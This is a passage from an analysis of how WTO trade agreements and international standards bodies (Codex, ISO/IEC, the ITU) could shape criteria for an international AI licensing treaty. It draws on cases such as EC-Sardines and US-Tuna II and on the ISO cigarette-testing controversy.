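In June 2015 the Appellate Body upheld the main findings against India. It concluded that the measures were neither "based on" the relevant standards nor in conformity with them, according to Just Food's *WTO backs US over India ban on poultry imports*. India also lacked an adequate scientific case for the measures. Saggi and Wu, in *Trade and Agricultural Disease*, treat these as separate requirements: a panel compares the measure with the international standard, and the government must also offer evidence that the restriction is necessary and rests on scientific principles.

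### Did WTO law make voluntary standards binding?

Codex describes its texts as voluntary, but many scholars argue that the SPS Agreement "hardened" them into something close to law. Bevilacqua calls their effect "quasi-binding" and attributes it to the link between the two systems. A state can easily defend a measure that follows the standard, but if it goes further it needs scientific proof, which is expensive and often contested, and it may face trade sanctions if it loses the dispute. Codex told WTO members in 1995 that its decisions now had a "semi-binding effect on governments" and that its negotiations had become more intense.

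Büthe gives a stronger version, in which any country that restricts trade with a rule not based on the standard bears the burden of proof. The negotiators may well have expected this, but the Appellate Body reversed a similar approach by the panel in the hormones case.

Fontanelli (2011), in *ISO and Codex Standards and International Trade Law*, challenges the idea of hardening. It argues that the presumption in article 3.2 protects states that conform to a standard but creates no presumption of illegality against those that do not. On this account, WTO judges do not enforce a standard as a safety rule. They use it in trade disputes as factual evidence of how much protection states can get without restricting trade more than necessary.

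The hormones case mostly supports Fontanelli. The Appellate Body expressly refused to make Codex standards obligatory, and the EU lost because it lacked a risk assessment, even where no standard existed. Bevilacqua points out that the United States and Canada later retaliated against EU trade with WTO approval. That is good evidence that SPS obligations can be enforced, but the EU had breached the risk assessment requirement in article 5.1, not a duty to follow Codex. The sanctions also failed to achieve harmonisation, since the EU kept its ban.

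India's case is better evidence for hardening, because the adjudicators did find a breach of article 3.1. In practice, the standard is close to compulsory for a state that has no science of its own to justify a stricter measure. The effect will be strongest on governments that cannot afford their own risk assessments, even though the rule is the same for everyone.

Standards can also influence states that never appear before a panel. Fontanelli cites reports alleging that Japan weakened its pesticide rules to avoid litigation. The scientific work behind a standard can also count against a state even if the standard does not bind it. The expert reports on which Codex had relied were among the studies that undermined the EU's ban. The cases did not make Codex standards binding, but a government advised that it would probably lose a dispute might treat them much as if they were.

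### A ceiling where a safety treaty needs a floor

All this pressure falls on states that want to be stricter than the standard. On paper, article 3.1 applies to lax states too, because it says that members "shall" base their measures on standards, and article 3.3 makes an exception only for higher protection. Some scholars, including Howse, have concluded that the duty is enforceable against weaker rules. Fontanelli doubts that this would ever matter, since exporters have little reason to complain that a foreign market is too easy to enter. Pauwelyn has noted that enforcement would oddly require the WTO to grant a request for more trade restriction. If nobody enforces the duty against weaker rules, the standard would work as a ceiling on protection, although its drafters may have intended it as a minimum.

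The Codex limit for zeranol in beef muscle, 2 µg/kg, illustrates the difference. Suppose one state allows 5 µg/kg, another 2 and a third only 0.5. The safety treaty in the right-hand column is also hypothetical. It requires each party to give consumers "at least the protection provided by the Codex limit".

| National limit | Under the SPS Agreement | Under the safety treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 µg/kg (lax) | Arguably a breach of article 3.1, but exporters have no reason to complain | Breach |
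| 2 µg/kg (matches Codex) | Presumed lawful | Complies |
| 0.5 µg/kg (strict) | Lawful only with a risk assessment that supports it, if an exporting state brings a case | Complies |

The strict state would have trouble justifying its limit of 0.5 µg/kg under the SPS Agreement. Codex's scientists thought 70 µg/kg safe, so the state would need evidence that they had missed something, or perhaps a serious study of misuse. Exporters whose meat contained 1 µg/kg would have good reason to press their government to sue. The same limit would comply with the safety treaty because it gives more protection than the treaty's minimum.

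A strict minimum can also be too rigid. Meat at the lax state's limit contains a fourteenth of the amount the scientists considered safe, yet the state breaks the safety treaty because Codex chose its own limit partly for the convenience of laboratories. A licensing treaty would have the same flaw if it made an AI standard a strict minimum and that standard set its pass mark at whatever current evaluations could measure reliably. The treaty might prohibit harmless departures from the standard, and it might also allow dangerous models if the tests could not detect the danger.

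### What a licensing treaty would have to change

Annex A is the most useful part of the SPS Agreement to copy, because it shows that states will name outside bodies in a treaty and accept their future output as a benchmark. The verb "base" is less suitable. If a treaty required governments to "base" licence criteria on a standard, a government could argue that it had adopted enough of the standard's elements, and the Appellate Body's caution suggests that a tribunal would not readily read in a stricter duty. The Law of the Sea Convention's "at least have the same effect as" expresses a minimum much more clearly.

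The treaty would also have to drop the SPS requirement that states justify stricter rules with a risk assessment, at least for rules on their own developers. After more than a decade of controversy, the EU could not produce an adequate assessment of the risks from misuse of the hormones. A licensing authority that wanted to stop a training run would probably have even less evidence, because the model would not exist yet. A provisional power like article 5.7 would help a little, but it is meant for cases where the missing evidence is expected within a reasonable time, and the state has to keep looking for it.

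Evidence poses a different problem when a state is accused of licensing too laxly. In SPS disputes, the complainant can usually read the rule it is challenging and show that the rule keeps out its exports. A state that suspected another of licensing unsafe models would need to know how that state's authority had applied its criteria, but only the developer and the authority would have the test results. The same problem could arise as with MGA, when two governments withheld safety studies as commercially confidential and the adjudicators did not make them hand the studies over. If the complaining state in a licensing dispute also had to make a prima facie case, a lax authority could protect itself by withholding that evidence.

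Two minor SPS provisions suggest a partial remedy. Article 5.8 obliges a state to explain a measure not based on a standard, but only to a member whose exports may suffer. Article 12.4 envisages a list of important standards on which members indicate which they apply to imports and why they do not apply the others. A licensing treaty could extend these ideas by requiring each authority to report how it applied the standard in every licence it granted, and by giving the other parties a right to question the report. Sensitive details would need protection, especially if a test described how to make a model do something dangerous.

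The WTO's sanctions would be harder to adapt to an AI treaty. The WTO sets the level of authorised retaliation by the trade the complaining state has lost, and American and Canadian beef exporters could calculate their losses. A state that licenses an unsafe model may cause its neighbours no loss until the model does harm, and by then a tariff on its exports would be of little use.

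## Deciding which standards bodies count: the TBT Agreement

A second trade treaty, the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement), also requires governments to use international standards but does not name the bodies that set them. It covers compulsory rules for all products, except health measures that fall under the SPS Agreement. Governments have argued since 1995 about which bodies count, and a licensing treaty that referred to "international AI standards" without naming a body would raise the same dispute.

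### What articles 2.4 and 2.5 require

Under the TBT Agreement, a technical regulation is a compulsory rule about a product's characteristics or the related production methods. A government that needs such a rule must use "relevant international standards", or the relevant parts of them, "as a basis for" it under article 2.4. This includes standards whose completion is imminent. The government need not use a standard that would be an "ineffective or inappropriate" way to achieve a legitimate aim, for instance because of climate, geography or "fundamental technological problems".

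Under article 2.5, if a rule is in accordance with a relevant international standard, a panel must presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade, unless the complaining state proves otherwise. The presumption applies only to rules that pursue one of the aims named in article 2.2, which are national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, and the protection of health, safety and the environment.

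Azevedo (2024) reports in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* that Australia invoked this presumption in one dispute to defend plain packaging for tobacco, relying on guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. The panel held that "in accordance with" requires a closer match than "as a basis for", and that the state claiming the presumption must prove it has met the conditions. The panel denied Australia the presumption because the guidelines were not a standard. One reason was that they did not set product requirements "for common and repeated use". Many AI guidelines would probably fail for the same reason.

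Wijkström and McDaniels (2013), in *International Standards and the WTO TBT Agreement*, identify the word "relevant" as a source of friction because, in practice, each government decides which standards are relevant. The two WTO staff members studied the "specific trade concerns" that governments raised in the WTO's TBT Committee up to November 2012. These are complaints about another member's rule that stop short of a formal dispute. International standards came up in 129 of the 364 concerns, and governments cited more than forty bodies. In an argument about olive oil, the United States refused to recognise the International Olive Council as an international standard-setter because its members came from Europe and the Mediterranean. The EU complained that the United States was departing from Codex.

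### Peru's sardines

The leading case on article 2.4 is *EC–Sardines* (2002), a dispute over tinned fish in which the WTO Appellate Body ruled in Peru's favour. A 1989 European regulation reserved the name "sardines" for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*. Peru exported another, *Sardinops sagax*, and wanted to sell it as "Peruvian sardines". A Codex standard allowed sellers to market that fish and 19 other species as "sardines" if they put the name of a country, an area or the species before the word.

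The EU argued that article 2.4 applied only when a government prepared or adopted a rule, so it had no duty to revisit a regulation from 1989. The Appellate Body disagreed because the article uses the present tense and because, on the EU's reading, a government could avoid a future standard by legislating before the standards body had finished. Governments therefore have a continuing duty to check their existing rules against new standards. In effect, article 2.4 is an undated reference to every standard that a qualifying body adopts, and a state with an AI licensing law might have to review that law each time a relevant standard is published.

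The EU also argued that only standards adopted by consensus counted. The Appellate Body pointed out that the TBT definition of a standard omits the consensus requirement in the ISO/IEC definition, and that a note extends the agreement to documents "not based on consensus". It took the omission to be deliberate. A standard adopted by a divided vote can therefore count even against the states that opposed it, although each standards body may still require consensus for its own purposes.

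A standard can be relevant to a regulation without matching it exactly. The EU claimed that its regulation dealt only with *Sardina pilchardus*, so the parts of the Codex standard on other fish were irrelevant. The Appellate Body compared this to claiming that a minimum driving age of 16 does not concern people under 16. By the same reasoning, a licence rule concerns the models it excludes from the market as well as those it allows.

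The words "as a basis for" require "a very strong and very close relationship" between the standard and the rule. A rule that contradicts the standard fails this test, as the EU's did by banning a name that Codex allowed. A government must also use every part of the standard that is relevant to the subject of its rule. This looks stricter than the SPS Agreement, which lets a measure be "based on" a standard while adopting only some of its elements. However, the Appellate Body declined to decide whether the two phrases mean the same thing.

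The Appellate Body reversed the panel on the burden of proof, following its hormones ruling. Peru had to show both that the EU had not used the standard and that the standard would have been an effective and appropriate way to achieve the EU's aims. Peru objected that a government might not explain its aims fully. The Appellate Body replied that article 2.5 obliges a government to explain its rule on request, and that members must assume one another's good faith.

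Peru had enough evidence to win anyway. The EU said it wanted to protect consumers and fair competition, but its argument depended on the claim that Europeans understood "sardines" to mean only *Sardina pilchardus*. The panel found that the evidence did not show this for most EU countries. As USTR's *Trade Description of Sardines* records, the Appellate Body upheld the finding that the Codex standard was not "ineffective or inappropriate".

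### Mexico's tuna

The EU never disputed that Codex was an international standards body. In *US–Tuna II* (2012), the main question under article 2.4 was whether the body behind the standard qualified as one. The United States withheld its "dolphin-safe" label from tuna if the fishing boat had deliberately encircled dolphins with its nets. Mexico followed a more permissive definition from the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP), a fisheries treaty for the eastern Pacific, which allowed encirclement if no dolphins were killed or seriously injured. Mexico argued that this definition was a relevant international standard, so the United States should have used it.

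The WTO Appellate Body held that an international standard must come from a body with "recognized activities in standardization" and with membership "open to the relevant bodies of at least all Members" of the WTO. The body does not have to be a formal organisation or have standards as its main work. It can qualify even if it has written only one standard, which would help a new body set up for AI.

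The AIDCP did not count as an international standards body because it was not open. A state could join only by invitation, and the existing parties had to agree on each invitation by consensus. Mexico argued that the invitation was a formality, but the Appellate Body said this would be true only if an invitation followed automatically once a state expressed interest, which Mexico had not shown. The United States therefore had no duty to use the AIDCP definition, though it still lost the case because its labelling rules discriminated against Mexican tuna.

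To decide what "open" means, the Appellate Body relied on a decision that the TBT Committee had adopted in 2000. The decision sets out six principles for developing international standards, which McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström (2018), in *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?*, explain in detail:

- Transparency: the body publishes its plans and drafts and invites comments.
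- Openness: the relevant bodies of all WTO members can take part at every stage, without discrimination.
- Impartiality and consensus: the procedure favours no supplier, country or region.
- Effectiveness and relevance: standards reflect current science and leave room for innovation.
- Coherence: the body avoids duplicating the work of other bodies.
- Development dimension: the body takes account of what prevents developing countries from participating.

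The Appellate Body gave this decision much more weight than the sardines panel, which had dismissed it as a mere "policy statement of preference". Every WTO member belongs to the TBT Committee, and the committee had adopted the decision by consensus to clarify the treaty's terms. The decision could therefore qualify as a later agreement on interpretation under the Vienna Convention. The Appellate Body also treated compliance with the principles as evidence that a body's activities were "recognized". If they all agreed, the parties to a licensing treaty could clarify a vague reference clause in the same way, without amending it.

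*Tuna* (2012), a commentary on a trade-law blog, observes that the ruling lets more kinds of body qualify but requires closer scrutiny of the quality of their standards. The ruling also makes the sardines decision on consensus less secure, because the Appellate Body expressly left open whether an international standard must be based on consensus, one of the principles to which it had just given greater legal weight.

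ISO, the IEC and several other bodies declare that they follow the six principles, but nobody routinely checks whether they do. According to McDaniels and colleagues, the TBT Committee has no role in monitoring compliance.

### Which sources of AI standards would qualify

Besides SC 42 and the ITU, the main candidates are the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association based in the United States, and the European committees CEN and CENELEC, which write standards to support EU law. Another candidate is an international network of government AI institutes, which nine countries and the EU launched in 2024 to cooperate on testing advanced models. No WTO panel has ruled on the AI work of any of these bodies, so the verdicts in this table are predictions.

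| Source | Who can take part | Would its standards probably count? |
|---|---|---|
| SC 42 (ISO and IEC) | National standards bodies | Yes |
| ITU | Governments, with companies in the technical work | Yes |
| IEEE | Individuals and companies from any country | Probably, though a government could contest it |
| CEN and CENELEC | National bodies in Europe | No, because they are regional |
| Network of AI institutes | Governments in the network | No, unless it admits any WTO member that asks |

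SC 42 is the safest choice, but its membership is less global in practice than its formal openness suggests. Azevedo counted 40 participating and 25 observing members in 2024, with few from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia. The Appellate Body has warned that accession rules that put some members at a practical disadvantage count against a body. A country that stays out for lack of money or experts is not excluded by an accession rule, so SC 42 would probably survive a challenge.

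If a panel read "at least all Members" literally, the ITU might not qualify, because Taiwan belongs to the WTO but not to the ITU. A panel would be unlikely to disqualify a UN agency for this reason.

The IEEE has declared that it follows the six principles, and people from any country can join. But the TBT definition refers to the "relevant bodies" of WTO members, which fits national delegations better than individual engineers. McDaniels and colleagues accept that international bodies use both kinds of membership.

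CEN and CENELEC have a joint AI committee that adopts ISO/IEC standards where suitable ones exist and writes its own otherwise. The EU could therefore still claim an international basis for a rule that followed an adopted ISO/IEC text, but it could not rely on article 2.5 if the rule followed a purely European standard.

The government institutes may well know more about testing frontier models than any committee in the table, but that expertise would not make up for closed membership. If the network's existing members decide who joins, it has the same problem as the AIDCP.

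### Open procedures and secret tests

Suppose a standard tested whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. If the standard included the questions and correct answers, it would be hazardous, and developers could train their models on it. Yet a body that follows the six principles publishes its drafts and gives every WTO member access at every stage, even members that others suspect of running weapons programmes. If the body shared the test only with trusted governments, its standard would probably no longer count as international.

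A licensing treaty could have an open standards body publish what the test must measure, who may run it, how to record the results and what counts as a fail, while licensing authorities write the test questions and keep them secret. The public part could qualify as an international standard. But the difficulty of the questions largely determines how strict the test is, so states without access to them would have to trust the authorities that wrote them.

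Article 10.8 of the TBT Agreement lets members withhold information if they consider disclosure contrary to their essential security interests. This would help a government that refused to hand over test questions, but it would not make a closed standards body open.

### How far the agreement reaches AI

The TBT Agreement covers products and their production methods. A car, robot or medical device that contains AI is plainly a product. A model that runs in the developer's data centre and reaches customers over the internet looks much more like a service. The leading companies supply most of their frontier models this way. Model weights that customers can download fall in between. Azevedo notes that WTO members have not agreed on how the existing agreements apply to digital products.

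Services come under a different treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services, which puts less pressure on states to follow international standards than the TBT Agreement does. Under article VI, adjudicators assessing a member's licensing requirements must take account of the international standards that the member applies, but the member need not adopt any. This test covers only sectors in which the member has made specific commitments. A licence rule for models supplied online would therefore be harder to challenge for departing from an ISO/IEC standard.

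A licensing duty that covered only training within a state's own territory would raise few trade problems, because it would not obstruct imports. But a developer could then train a model abroad and sell it to customers in the state that would have refused the licence. To prevent this, the state would probably also have to restrict unlicensed foreign models, which would give other governments grounds for a trade complaint.

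### AI rules in the WTO committees

The TBT Agreement, much like the SPS Agreement, requires members to notify each other of planned rules that depart from international standards. Azevedo estimates that by July 2024 members had notified about 500 measures on digital products, including drones, connected devices and medical software as well as AI, and that about 51 of these had led to trade concerns. Both figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search whose results Azevedo sorted by hand.

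The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021, even though the draft covered AI systems that were not part of any physical product. In March 2022, China complained that the definition of an AI system was too broad and asked the EU to remove the authorities' power to inspect source code. The EU replied that its definition built on one from the OECD, and that authorities could inspect source code only after a reasoned request, to check whether a high-risk system complied. China later objected to the conformity assessment procedures and the size of the penalties. A licensing authority might also need access to model weights and unpublished test results, so it should expect a stronger version of the complaint about source code.

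The AI Act's stated aims only partly satisfy article 2.5, although Azevedo suggests that they would satisfy it. The list in article 2.2 covers health and safety and consumer protection (as the prevention of deception), but not the quality requirements, harmonisation and fundamental rights that the notification also mentioned. A licence rule to protect public safety or national security would fit the list better.

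Freight News' *Members address current trade tensions transparency at Goods Council meeting* lists another EU proposal, a revised Cybersecurity Act, among the new concerns raised in the WTO's goods council in 2026. According to Third World Network, China also criticised the proposal in the services council for bringing "non-technical risks" into 18 sectors. The dispute is largely about how far the EU may judge suppliers by their home country. A licence criterion based on a developer's nationality would provoke the same objection, and a technical standard could do little to justify the criterion.

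### Attacking and defending a stricter licence rule

Suppose State B bans the sale of any device with a frontier model installed unless an outside evaluator has tested the model for dangerous capabilities. A developer in State C follows ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, and wants to sell its devices in State B without that test. The example uses devices so that the TBT Agreement clearly applies.

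State C would first look for discrimination. If State B's evaluators tested domestic models promptly but made foreign developers wait a year, State B would probably lose under article 2.1, however good the test was.

State C's argument under article 2.4 is weaker. ISO/IEC 42001 may be relevant to the rule, since both concern AI risk. But the standard describes how a company should organise its work and does not set out whether any particular model is safe to sell, so State B can argue that its test does not contradict the standard. State C would have a much better case if ISO and IEC had published a standard for dangerous-capability tests with a lower pass mark. State B would then be banning models that met the standard, much as the EU banned a name that Codex permitted.

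Even then, State C would have to prove that the standard was good enough for State B's purposes. In the tuna case, the panel found that Mexico had not shown that the AIDCP definition could achieve American aims at the level of protection the United States had chosen. State B could cite models that met the standard but behaved dangerously, or argue that AI had advanced so far since the standard's publication as to create a "fundamental technological problem". According to Azevedo, WTO adjudicators had not interpreted that phrase as of 2024.

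State C's best argument might be that the rule restricts trade more than necessary, in breach of article 2.2, because State B could accept test results from evaluators in State C. Article 6.1 already requires governments to accept foreign results whenever possible, if they are satisfied that the procedures give equivalent assurance. State B would need a specific reason to distrust those evaluators. The Appellate Body asks how far a measure contributes to its aim and accepts a partial contribution, so State B would not have to show that its own test caught every dangerous model.

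State B would be in a stronger position than the EU was in the hormones dispute, because the TBT Agreement has no equivalent of the SPS rule that every measure must be based on a risk assessment. Article 2.2 only requires governments to take account of the risks, and it lists "available scientific and technical information" among the relevant considerations.

National security would help State B further, since article 2.2 names it as a legitimate objective. Article 5.4, which covers testing and certification procedures, also lists it as a reason for not following an international guide. If the danger is urgent, article 2.10 lets a government adopt a rule without advance notice and notify the other members immediately afterwards. The government must still describe the urgent problem and let those members comment.

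Trading partners are unlikely to accept a bare claim of security. China required mobile phones to support its own wireless security standard, WAPI, as well as the international one. China said the international standard alone was not secure enough, but the United States and the EU contested the requirement, as Wijkström and McDaniels recount. The TBT Agreement mentions security in its preamble but has no general security exception. The WTO's general agreement on goods has an exception for essential security interests, but lawyers disagree about whether it can excuse a breach of the TBT Agreement.

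A legal victory for State C might also be hard to enforce. The Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a losing state can block a panel report by appealing, unless the two sides have agreed on another procedure. A licensing treaty could bar its parties from bringing trade complaints against the measures it requires, but this would not bind WTO members outside the treaty, which are the states most likely to complain.

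### A closed list or open criteria

In the Doha Round, the trade negotiations that began in 2001, WTO members discussed whether to name the relevant standards bodies, as the SPS Agreement does. Supporters expected a list to draw more countries into the same bodies and reduce differences between national rules. Opponents replied that naming a body would mean endorsing everything it produced without reviewing it. Members discussed the six principles as a possible compromise, but the talks stalled without a decision.

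McDaniels and colleagues examined 260 regional trade agreements, 200 of which dealt with technical barriers. Of those 200, 55 adopted the six principles, about 3% named standards bodies for general use, and another 2% named them for particular products such as electronics. Most neither adopted the principles nor named any bodies, and none explained how a government should decide whether a standard satisfies the principles.

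Trade negotiators can tolerate this vagueness because they can leave most disagreements until a particular product causes trouble, but a licensing authority needs an answer before a developer starts training. Under open criteria, two bodies could both qualify and publish different standards, and a government could adopt whichever was easier on its own companies. A similar conflict has already arisen in food trade, where Brazil and Australia objected to an EU rule on frozen poultry because it departed from the animal health organisation's definition of fresh meat, though it appeared to match the Codex definition. The problem could be worse for AI because governments have more influence in some bodies than in others. Azevedo cites a report in *The Economist* that China has tried to shift standards work to the ITU, where it has more influence than in company-led bodies.

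Open criteria also let a government challenge a standard by objecting to the procedure that produced it. When other members complained that American packaging rules for lithium batteries on aircraft were stricter than ICAO's, the United States replied in part that ICAO decided by vote and did not follow the six principles. The United States used this argument to defend stricter rules, but a state that wanted weaker AI tests could use it too.

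A closed list avoids these disputes but makes the treaty depend on bodies that may refuse the work, do it badly or never finish it. Some trade agreements have therefore left their lists partly open. Switzerland and China agreed that standards from ISO, IEC, ITU and Codex "in particular" would count as relevant. The EU and South Korea named ISO, IEC and ITU for the safety of electronic products and let their joint trade committee add others.

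A licensing treaty would probably do better to name one body for each subject and use open criteria to decide whether to keep it. A clause might read: "Parties shall apply the standard for dangerous-capability testing adopted by body X. The Conference of the Parties shall review every three years whether body X meets the conditions in Annex 1, and may designate another body." Developers would know which standard applied, and a party that disliked a particular test could not avoid it by questioning the body's procedures during a licensing decision.

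The parties would still have to decide who could join body X. If they admitted only one another, they could discuss sensitive tests more freely, but the results would not count as international standards under the TBT Agreement unless any WTO member could join the treaty. Without that status, a party that applied the tests to imported products could not rely on the presumption in article 2.5. Opening body X to every WTO member would make the presumption available, but it would also let states help set licence criteria that they had accepted no duty to apply.

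## How standards are written and how much industry shapes them

Countries that join a treaty naming a standards body to write its licence criteria also accept how that body works, including who drafts its standards. Companies have no vote of their own at Codex, ISO or IEC, but they take part in nearly every stage before the vote.

### From proposal to adoption at Codex

Codex standards usually start with a government. Governments often propose standards that match their own production practices, after working with like-minded states, producer groups and companies. *Industrial meat in Canada, growth promoters, and the struggle* (Smythe, 2024) draws on Codex reports, interviews with Canadian negotiators and years of observing the meetings.

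The procedure then has eight steps. The Commission, in which all 189 members sit, approves the new work (step 1). The secretariat arranges a first draft (step 2), members and observers comment on it (step 3), and a specialist committee revises it (step 4). The Commission decides whether the draft should go further (step 5). After another round of comments and revision (steps 6 and 7), the Commission adopts the final text (step 8). It can skip the second round if the draft is uncontroversial.

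Delegates normally decide by consensus. If that fails, a simple majority of the votes cast is enough, as in the 2012 vote on ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner.

For drug residues, a panel of outside scientists called JECFA first estimates a safe intake, as it did for zeranol, and the committee then negotiates the limit. The UN's food and health agencies choose the panel's members. The arrangement keeps the safety estimate away from trade negotiators, but JECFA does not run its own trials and relies heavily on studies from the drug's manufacturer, because few others have any reason to pay for them.

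Smythe notes that food processors and biotechnology firms also attend the meetings, either as recognised observers, who may speak, or as members of a government's delegation. A company scientist in a delegation may help write the government's position, which is harder for outsiders to see than a speech by an observer.

Governments also influence Codex standards. The country that chairs a committee hosts and pays for its meetings, so countries that volunteer tend to have a large stake in the subject. The United States has chaired the committee on veterinary drug residues, where members fought over growth drugs, and Canada has long chaired the one on food labelling. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, all food exporters, meet beforehand to agree on their positions. The EU can speak for all its members, but Codex counts their 27 votes individually.

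The exporters' influence over the standard did not always get them what they wanted. Canada argued for years that only the safety of eating the meat should matter, not animal welfare. It still could not export meat produced with these drugs to several markets, and many Canadian pork producers stopped using the drugs.

### How ISO and IEC reach a vote

Some of the national standards bodies that make up ISO and IEC are government agencies and others are private associations, so a state that joined a licensing treaty might have no power to tell its national body how to vote. It could, however, instruct its own delegation at Codex.

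A new project needs the support of two thirds of the committee's participating members that vote. On a large committee such as the AI subcommittee, SC 42, at least five of them must also promise to supply experts. Those experts form a working group and write the draft. National bodies nominate them, but they are supposed to contribute as individuals. Many work for companies with an interest in the result. The national bodies then comment on the draft until the committee reaches consensus, which ISO and IEC define as the absence of sustained opposition on important points.

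Finally, the national bodies vote on a nearly finished draft, and sometimes again on the final text. The draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count.

Roberts and Ziosi put SC 42's participating membership at 45. If all 45 voted and nobody else did, 12 objections would be enough to block a standard. If 15 of them abstained, eight would be enough. Experts they interviewed said that members from the Global South often abstain because they take less part in the discussions. Some interviewees also described large technology companies placing staff on several national committees. Since each country has one vote, a company that persuades several national bodies can gain far more influence than it would through a single delegation.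 Roberts and Ziosi do not identify a ballot that a company decided in this way, but the thresholds make it feasible.

The rule about technical reasons also favours well-resourced participants. A national body may simply think that a test accepts too much risk. To make its vote count, it has to present that judgement as a technical defect, which is much easier with data and specialists. Companies can take part in the two systems at these points:

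| Stage | Codex | ISO and IEC |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Companies lobby governments or help them prepare the proposal | Companies sit on the national committees that make proposals |
| Drafting | Companies comment through governments or as observers | Company employees serve as experts and often write the text |
| Evidence | Manufacturers supply most safety studies | Companies supply test methods and results |
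| Chairing | The host government provides the chair | Company employees can lead projects and working groups |
| Final vote | Governments and the EU | National standards bodies |

### Counting companies in the room

The best-known count of who attends Codex meetings comes from *Cracking the Codex* (1993), by Avery, Drake and Lang, which used attendance lists from meetings between 1989 and 1991. About a quarter of the participants represented industry and about 1% represented public-interest groups. The SPS Agreement later gave Codex standards their weight in trade law, so both companies and consumer groups now have more reason to attend, and the figures may no longer be a good guide to the balance between them.

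*International Rules, Food Safety and the Poor Developing Country Livestock Producer* (Nelson, 2005) relied on interviews with officials and national delegates instead of a headcount. It found that industry and consumer groups were both much more active than anyone speaking for poor farmers, in lobbying and in shaping the scientific debate. It also distinguished "repeat players", who attend year after year, from "one-shotters", who attend when a decision affects them. Repeat players know the procedure and the people, and can give way on one standard in return for help on another.

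*Bias Baked In* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, reported that 55% of the 143 members of CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four people each. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, and it counted consultants together with company staff, although some of the consultants may have had public clients. Even so, the committee's membership matters more than it would if its standards had no legal effect, because they will carry a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

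Counting committee members can also understate the imbalance. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted experts whom Big Tech pays to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil-society experts who struggle to find five hours. At those rates, a committee with equal numbers from each side would have 16 hours of company work for every hour from civil society. This is one person's estimate and probably extreme, but it is consistent with another interviewee's remark that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

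Roberts and Ziosi interviewed people who write standards. They also interviewed people who use standards or work in rival organisations, partly because the writers have an interest in defending their institutions. One interviewee called AI the most diverse standards process they had taken part in. But the interviewees considered small companies, among other groups, underrepresented, so "industry influence" here mostly means the influence of large firms.

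Not every frontier developer shapes standards yet. Several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from standards committees, according to interviewees. They had no tradition of taking part and little commercial need for the standards. This would probably change if a licence depended on the standard, because the firms with the most to gain from a weak test would have a strong reason to learn the procedure and could easily afford to.

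### Cigarettes and the smoking machine

The ISO method for measuring cigarette emissions shows what can happen when a regulated industry helps write the test. EU law limits a cigarette's emissions to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide. Under the ISO method, a machine smokes the cigarette and a laboratory measures the emissions.

The smoking machine takes a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. Chemists at the American Tobacco Company described this pattern in 1936, and the US Federal Trade Commission adopted a similar one in the 1960s. ISO's tobacco committee later made it an international standard. In *Whose standard is it, anyway?*, Bialous and Yach (2001) examined internal industry documents that had become public and traced much of the committee's work to CORESTA, a research organisation funded by the tobacco companies. CORESTA played a major part in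 producing the evidence and proposing methods that ISO adopted.

Many cigarettes have tiny holes around the filter. When the machine puffs, air enters through the holes and dilutes the smoke, which lowers the readings. Smokers often cover some of the holes with their lips or fingers, and take larger or more frequent puffs to get enough nicotine. Company documents from American litigation show that manufacturers had long known this.

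A stricter method, which Canada introduced, uses 55-millilitre puffs every 30 seconds and blocks the holes. If half of each puff in the ISO test is air from the holes, the ISO machine draws 17.5 millilitres of smoke a minute through the tobacco, while the Canadian one draws 110, more than six times as much. The difference per cigarette is smaller because the cigarette burns down faster. Still, when the Dutch public health institute RIVM tested 100 brands with a similar intense method in 2018, the readings were at least twice as high as in the ISO test. Almost all the brands would have exceeded the EU limits.

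The EU's 2014 Tobacco Products Directive nevertheless requires the ISO method. Article 4 cites three ISO standards by number without a date, one for each substance. It also bars tobacco companies from owning or controlling the laboratories that verify the measurements, but the method itself came from a committee in which the industry had great influence.

In 2018, ISO published a method with an intense puffing pattern, but under new numbers. The directive's undated reference did not cover the new method because it cited the old numbers. The directive lets the European Commission change the measurement method, but the old one still applied when the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union.

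The Dutch anti-smoking foundation Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd and other organisations brought that case. They asked the Dutch authorities to measure cigarettes as people smoke them and to take those above the limits off the market. The authorities refused, and a court in Rotterdam referred the case to the Court of Justice.

In February 2022 the court held that the directive requires the ISO methods and upheld its validity. The foundation had relied on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which obliges states to protect their health policies from the industry's interests. The court replied that the treaty does not prohibit all industry participation, so the companies' role in drafting the standards was not enough to invalidate the reference to them. It also declined to consider the 2018 measurements, because it judges a law's validity on the information available when the legislature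 adopted it. In the foundation's favour, the court held that the standards could not bind the general public because the EU had not published them in its Official Journal, although they could bind companies with access to them through national standards bodies. The Rotterdam court then had to decide the case.

Manufacturers could design a cigarette around the test so that the readings were misleadingly low, even if independent laboratories followed the method faithfully and nobody falsified a result. An AI test used in a licensing treaty could fail in the same way if it measured a model without tools and with a short time limit, while customers ran it for hours with access to software and the internet. Hiring an independent evaluator would not help if the standard required the evaluator to test the model under those restrictions. If the treaty did not specify who may write the test, a court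 might well treat the developers' role as the EU court treated the tobacco companies'.

The comparison is imperfect, because the tobacco industry spent decades deceiving the public about its product, and AI developers also have good reasons to want accurate tests, since they need to know what their own models can do. But a company could use a demanding test internally and still argue for an easier one as the condition of its licence.

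### What it means for China to lead a standard

China announced in November 2026 that it had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) attributes the figure to the State Administration for Market Regulation, the government agency responsible for standards. Working with leading companies and research institutions, the agency led the development of 29 standards on general subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness. It also coordinated 15 technical bodies that worked on 49 standards for particular sectors.

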